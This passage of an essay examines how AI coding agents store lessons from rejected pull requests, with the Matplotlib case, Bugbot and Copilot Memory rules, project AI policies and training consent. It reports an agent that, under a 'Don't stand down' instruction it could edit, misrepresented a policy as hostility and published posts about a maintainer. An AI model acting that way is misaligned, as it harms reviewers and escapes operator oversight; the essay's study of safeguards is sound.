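| Fight back against rejections | No |

The proposal was closed because it broke a policy. Only later did the maintainers decide that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth merging. An agent that drew the third lesson, storing this later judgment as the reason for the closure, might have submitted a sturdier version and broken the same policy again.

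The agent's claim that some people block AI submissions regardless of merit was partly true, since the rule for this issue excluded all AI-written code. But the agent left out the rule's purpose, which was to teach people, and the omission made a limited restriction look like hostility.

In the thread, Shambaugh held whoever had deployed the agent responsible for its conduct. This seems right, because only the operator could make sure the agent learned the proper lesson. Shambaugh could write a public explanation, partly for future agents that might read it, but couldn't edit the agent's files. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

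The agent later asked in a comment what an operator could do beyond "adding a system prompt note". An operator can, for example, stop the agent, require approval before it publishes anything or remove its access to the blog. A written lesson alone might not have worked, since the agents that Yang and colleagues tested rarely withdrew their work even when told that a project banned AI contributions.

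### Notes about the people who review the agent

OpenClaw agents load a file called SOUL.md, which describes their personality and goals. In MJ Rathbun's version, one instruction was "Don't stand down", and another was to update the file as the agent learned who it was. The agent had to tell its user about any change but didn't need permission.

Informing the user is a weak safeguard if the user has stopped paying attention. It is even weaker when the lesson is about a reviewer, because the agent is judging a dispute it took part in. A false note about a date library might cause one bad pull request, but a note to fight back would change how the agent responds to every later rejection, including those meant to correct it.

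An agent probably needs to record some things about its reviewers. For example, "The billing maintainer wants to approve every new package" is a requirement that anyone can check with the maintainer. The agent could save requirements like this as quotations with links, subject to the operator's review. It could never save guesses about motives, such as "The billing maintainer feels threatened by AI", which it won't need for any future task. The operator should also give the agent read-only access to the file that sets its goals.

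Maintainers can't be expected to spend time checking the private notes of every stranger's agent. The operator chose to run the agent, so the operator should review its notes. Experiments by Liang and colleagues suggest that people miss harmful notes even when they read them, so an unattended agent still needs approval for actions such as publishing a post about a named person.

Agents still need a way to object, since reviewers make mistakes. An agent can comment to ask why its proposal was rejected, which lets the maintainer correct a misunderstanding and leaves the decision with the project.

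### When one reviewer's preference becomes a rule

Inside a company, the harder cases involve colleagues with different tastes. Nearly one in five of the rejected CodeRabbit comments conflicted with a developer's personal preference. A system that turned each of these preferences into a shared rule would let whoever rejects the most proposals set the team's style.

Copilot Memory limits this by keeping shared facts about a repository separate from personal preferences. A user's preferences apply in every repository they work in, but don't affect anyone else's work. GitHub extended these preferences to companies in June 2026, and *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026) gives communication style, choice of tools and git conventions as examples. Copilot Memory is off by default on the company plans. If a company turns it on, its administrators can view and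 delete the memories, according to GitHub.

The separation works well for a developer who likes short explanations but less well for reviewers, because the preference belongs to the person who starts the agent rather than the person who will judge the result.

Bugbot makes it easier to turn one person's view into a shared rule, because Cursor describes no vote or approval step for rules saved with an "@cursor remember" comment. Bugbot also reviews everyone who contributes to an enabled repository, whether or not they belong to the team, so an outside volunteer can receive criticism based on a rule they had no part in making.

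A requirement from a person with authority over the code, such as the auditors' rule for billing, can reasonably bind everyone who works on that code. A matter of taste should stay personal until the team adopts it, for example by merging a pull request that adds it to the rulebook.

### Which rule wins

Bugbot combines rules from several levels into one block of text. Team rules, which administrators write for all the team's repositories, come first. The project's BUGBOT.md files follow, then learned rules, and finally rules written by hand for one repository. Individual users have no level of their own and can only choose when Bugbot reviews their pull requests.

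Cursor calls this an order of inclusion and doesn't state that earlier rules override later ones. If two rules contradict each other, both are given to the model, and the order doesn't settle which one it follows. Rank has a clearer effect in Bugbot, which includes at most 100,000 characters of rules in a review. It may leave some rules out, but it gives priority to team rules that an administrator has marked as required.

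Suppose a company requires all its teams to use an approved date library, but the billing module's own file prohibits outside packages. Billing has to use the library if the higher-level rule takes precedence, but can't if the more specific one does. The reasons behind the rules are a better guide than their level or specificity. If the company only wants to keep code consistent, it can make an exception for billing. If it made the rule because home-made date calculations had caused wrong payments, the auditors may need to examine the library so that billing can use it too. A company could mark the few rules that allow no exceptions and let the narrower rule take precedence in all other cases.

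Two reviewers of equal rank may also disagree about the same code. The four places for keeping lessons handle this differently:

- A store of cases can keep both decisions, with the reviewers' names, so a later agent can see that the question is open.
- A rulebook needs one answer, so the team has to settle the disagreement or leave the rule out.
- Training tends to blend the decisions. If one reviewer accepts every outside package and the other rejects every one, a model that can't tell their projects apart learns that packages succeed about half the time.
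- An automatic check enforces one reviewer's view on everybody, including the other reviewer.

Storing cases is therefore the safest choice while the reviewers disagree. The agent can ask them before it starts work that depends on the answer.

### Settling disputes with provenance

Suppose one billing maintainer wants to delete the ban on outside packages and another insists that the auditors still need it. If the rule links to the comment that prompted it, the team can see who asked for it and when, and can check with the auditors. Without the link, the maintainers have to rely on memory. Copilot's citations to code wouldn't help, because they don't show who made the decision.

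The Matplotlib case shows how difficult a dispute becomes without this record. The operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had entered SOUL.md. Shambaugh therefore couldn't tell whether a person had made the agent combative or whether it had gradually rewritten its own instructions. Shambaugh had to infer who had written the posts from clues such as spelling mistakes, the timing of activity and the shape of the apostrophes. A dated history of the file showing who made each edit would have answered much of this.

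That history has to be stored where the agent can't rewrite it. It should also link to the original event, because secondhand accounts can be wrong. An Ars Technica article about the case contained quotations that Shambaugh had never written. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. An agent that learned from the article would have attributed false statements to a real maintainer, with a respectable news outlet as its source.

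To help settle disputes, the stored record of the billing closure should also include the policy in force at the time, who wrote the lesson, and who approved it. Recording the writer separately matters because a model may have added conditions the reviewer never mentioned, as happened at GA technologies.

### Whether a rejection counts in another project

Open-source projects differ on whether they accept work from agents, so an agent that generalised from the closure at Matplotlib would be wrong about some of them. The Carpentries, which teaches programming and data skills to researchers, also bans contributions by agents. *Updated guidelines for using AI tools when contributing to CPython*, which covers the main implementation of Python, is more permissive and makes the person who submits a change accountable for it, however they produced it. The discussion *Proposal to strengthen SciPy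 AI policy* includes the policy of mypy, a tool that checks Python code for errors. Mypy's policy is neutral about AI assistance in general, but maintainers will close a new contributor's pull request if a model wrote most of it with little human input.

| Project | Treatment of AI contributions |
|---|---|
| Matplotlib | Agents may not open issues or pull requests, or comment |
| The Carpentries | No contributions by agents |
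| mypy | AI assistance allowed, with a stricter rule for new contributors |
| CPython | The person who submits the work is accountable for it |

Even within Matplotlib, the lesson depends on the date. The project's earlier guide asked contributors who used AI to understand their changes and be able to explain them, but it didn't mention agents. Matplotlib's current *Contributing guide* prohibits agents from interacting with the project, but still lets people use AI to understand the code, get ideas or translate their comments. The project's pull request template asks them to disclose any AI use. A note that Matplotlib "bans AI" would therefore be too broad.

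People can deliberately transfer a rule from one project to another. In February 2026, Matteo Golin called a vote on whether Apache NuttX, an operating system for small devices, should adopt Matplotlib's AI policy almost word for word. Jehudi (2026) suggested softer wording that would let the project reject poor work by agents "while keeping the path open for good use". The vote let people at NuttX decide whether Matplotlib's reasons applied to them. An agent that remembered Matplotlib's ban and applied it to NuttX would have skipped that step.

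By default, a rejection should therefore bind agents only in the project where it happened. An agent that remembers the Matplotlib rejection should look for a policy on AI contributions before it starts work on another project's beginner tasks, but it shouldn't assume what the policy will be. Copilot follows this principle by using facts about a repository only in that repository. Bugbot's team rules can cover many repositories, which makes sense when one company is responsible for all of them.

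### Consent to training on rejections

Training removes the boundary between projects, so one user's refusals can change what the agent offers to people who never saw the original proposal.

Under Cursor Tab's example rewards, a suggestion is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. If 30% of users welcome a certain kind of suggestion and the model can't distinguish them from other users, it will show the suggestion to everyone. If a third of the users who welcomed it then change their minds, acceptance falls to 20% and the model learns to stop showing it, even to the people who still want it. Frequent users may also have more influence. If training counts every decision equally, someone who makes 500 decisions a month counts as much as 50 people who make ten each.

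In March 2026, GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* that from 24 April it would train its models on interaction data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. Copilot Business and Enterprise are not affected. The data include what users type, what Copilot produces, code snippets and the surrounding context. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, they also include file names, repository structure and users' feedback. GitHub can share the data with Microsoft, its parent company, but not with other model providers. Earlier opt-outs remain in force.

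Users may benefit, since GitHub reported that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates. But it is unclear how much of code review the terms cover. A suggestion that a user dismisses in their own session is plainly interaction data. A maintainer who closes a pull request that somebody else made with Copilot may not be using Copilot, so the maintainer's settings may not affect whether the rejection becomes training data.

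Code also often belongs to someone other than the person typing. Washington State University responded to the change by restricting personal plans. Its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars their use with institutional code unless the user has turned off training and obtained written approval in advance. The university reasonably treats the decision as its own, since an employee who didn't opt out could otherwise give away information about its code.

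A user who opts out of training can still be affected by lessons drawn from other people's decisions. Business customers are in this position by default, because their interactions stay out of the training data while the models they use may learn from individual subscribers, whose projects may have quite different needs. Opting out later can keep new rejections out of future training, but it doesn't remove what a model has already learned from the old ones.
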